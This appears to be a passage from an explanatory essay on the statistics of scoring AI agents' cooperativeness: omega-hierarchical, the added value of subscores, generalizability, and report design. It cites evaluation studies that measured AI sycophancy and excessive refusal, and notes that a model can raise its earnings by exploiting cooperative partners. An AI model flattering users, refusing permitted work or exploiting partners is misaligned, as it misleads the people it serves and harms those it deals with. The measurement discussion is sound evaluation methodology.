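Of the total variance of 16.5, 13.5 is reliable (13.5 ÷ 16.5 = 0.82), but only 9 comes from the general factor (9 ÷ 16.5 = 0.55). The other 4.5 of reliable variance is specific to giving or to reciprocity. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used reliability statistic, would be 0.76 here, which a reader could easily mistake for the strength of the general factor. In *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005) prove that these three coefficients are not equivalent.

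Adding more games of the same two kinds would bring the total's reliability close to 1, but would not raise the general share above 0.67, because the group factors' contribution to the total grows along with the general factor's. Adding new kinds of game raises this limit, to 0.86 with six equally distinct kinds.

With only two groups of games, the general share is also uncertain, even with unlimited data. In the example, indicators correlate at 0.50 within a group and 0.25 between groups. The same correlations would arise if the giving games loaded at 0.71 on the general factor and had no factor of their own, while the reciprocity games loaded on it at 0.35, but the general share would then be 0.61. Zinbarg, Revelle and Yovel warn in *Estimating ωh for structures containing two group factors* that any estimate with two groups depends on an added assumption and may be biased if that assumption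 is wrong. A battery built to estimate omega-hierarchical should therefore have at least three kinds of game.

The percentage of variance that the first component explains can be nearly the same whether or not the games share a general factor, so it can't substitute for the general share. Suppose six games form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.80 within each group and zero between the groups. These games have no general factor, but their first component explains 43% of the variance. In the example with a general share of 0.55, the first component explains 46%.

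For the Norwegian panel's four games, the loadings calculated earlier give an omega-hierarchical of about 0.46, so a total of the four decisions would correlate at 0.68 with the factor they share. That correlation is useful for comparing large groups of people but too weak for judging one person.

### When a separate score is worth printing

Printing every score is no automatic improvement, because a detailed profile can consist mostly of noise. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for educational tests, where a subscore is the score on one part, such as mathematics. A subscore adds value only if it estimates the test-taker's true level on that part better than the total does:

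reliability of the subscore > (correlation of the true subscore with the observed total)².

In the example with six indicators, each group's subscore has a reliability of 0.75, and the right-hand side is 0.61. Both subscores are worth printing. For two subscores with the same variance and reliability, the rule simplifies to

reliability > (ρ² + 2ρ − 1) ÷ 2ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two after correction for noise. If ρ is 0.5, a reliability of 0.25 is enough. If ρ is 0.85, the subscores need 0.84.

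Under this rule, the two earlier estimates of the corrected Norwegian correlation between giving and contributing lead to opposite conclusions. If the correlation is 0.35, separate scores add value however noisy they are. If it is 0.88, they don't, because they would need a reliability of 0.87 and that estimate assumed 0.25.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) describes a survey of 25 educational tests, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. To have added value, subscores generally needed about 20 questions each and corrected correlations with each other below about 0.85. The researchers also cut the mathematics and science parts of a test for prospective teachers to ten questions each and picked out 384 people who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science. On a parallel set of questions, only 68% of them did better in mathematics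 than in science.

Separate scores for the parts of an educational test often add little to the total because the parts measure nearly the same ability. Cooperation games usually differ enough to justify separate scores, and the bigger problem is too few trials. The frontier models in Affonso's battery had about seven trials per cooperation game, so a profile of those scores would show many strengths and weaknesses that would disappear on a second run. A weighted average of each behavior's own score and the total can give a better estimate of that behavior. In the teachers' test, this average was more accurate than either score alone for all four subjects.

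As *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out, the comparison also treats estimated reliabilities and correlations as exact. With only 25 models, these estimates are far from exact. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether a subscore's advantage is larger than chance would produce.

### Whether a total carries over to other tests

A buyer will use an agent in situations that no battery contains. Generalizability analysis estimates how far a model's average would hold up if researchers had chosen other tests and other conditions. The coefficient is

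G = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance of a model's average),

where the error comes from models doing unusually well or badly on the particular tests and conditions chosen. A G of 1 means that differences between the averages would stay the same with any other choice, and a G of 0 means that they reveal nothing beyond the tests used.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calculated G for a composite AI safety score. It tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organize a model's work, for instance by splitting a question among several calls to the model. Across 60,112 scored answers, G was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

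The published estimates imply that the models' underlying averages have a standard deviation of only about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points. Most of this error comes from models ranking differently on different tests. With 12 tests and 8 scaffolds instead of 4 of each, the projected generalizability coefficient (G) is 0.51.

The interval is very wide because the calculation rests on five models. (The sixth had no valid results on one test.) Sixty thousand answers measure those five precisely but give little information about how models in general differ. Gringras obtained the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, allowing repeats, and fewer than 4% of such draws contain all five. Reasonable changes to the analysis also changed G substantially: it was 0.58 without the sycophancy test, 0.37 with a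 method that could include the sixth model, and 0 with the data before exclusions.

The study shows that nobody should approve or reject a model based on this particular safety composite. It doesn't show that safety composites are worthless, and Gringras doesn't claim that it does. The figure also doesn't apply to cooperativeness, because none of the four tests is a game. A comparable study of cooperation would vary the games, opponents, wordings and payoff units, and would need dozens of models from many developers more than extra trials.

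### What a defensible report contains

Gringras proposes a scorecard that gives a separate rate for every combination of test and scaffold, with no total. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in social dilemmas, similarly measures direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity (responding to how a player has treated others) and group behavior alongside the overall cooperation rate. A report on cooperativeness should start from a profile like these, with punishment in its own column and the number of trials beside each score.

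Anyone choosing a single agent has to trade some behaviors off against others, and a published total at least makes that trade-off visible. The OECD accepts composite scores without objectively correct weights as long as the whole process is transparent. For a cooperativeness total, that means reporting the weights, the rescaling, and the rule for combining scores, with a reason for each. Weighting all games equally is justified only if the games were chosen so that equal weights make sense.

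Readers also need to know how easily the ranking changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, is a good model because it reports what happens to the ranking when one of its nine measures is left out, when two groups of measures get equal weight, and when the median replaces the mean. For agents A and B, such a check would show that either can rank first, depending on how the score is calculated.

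The report should give the sampling error alongside that check, because it may be larger than the effect of the weights. If each score for A and B came from 25 independent trials, A's lead of 0.075 with double weight on giving would have a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.22. With 100 trials per score, the interval would just exclude zero. Neither interval accounts for the effect of rewording the prompts, so evaluators should repeat at least some games with different wording and units and report how far the scores move.

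The last item is the use for which the score has been validated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play one another in four social dilemmas. In the ordinary one-shot games, all six always defected, so a total from those games could not have distinguished them. Cooperation became common under some other arrangements, especially when players could sign binding contracts or delegate their choices to a mediator. *CoopEval* ranks models by what they earn against the others. That is a sensible measure for someone who wants an agent that does well in such settings, but a poor measure of prosociality, because a model can also earn more by exploiting cooperative partners.

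Weights should come from the same kind of evidence. A buyer who needs an agent for long-term dealings with the same partners has reason to weight conditional cooperation heavily and would probably choose B. If the agent will mostly divide resources among people who can't respond, giving and restraint matter more, which favors A. Testing either choice requires a record of how agents with different profiles performed in that job. A behavior that helps with one outcome can hurt another, as the game scores that predicted AI teams' results showed.
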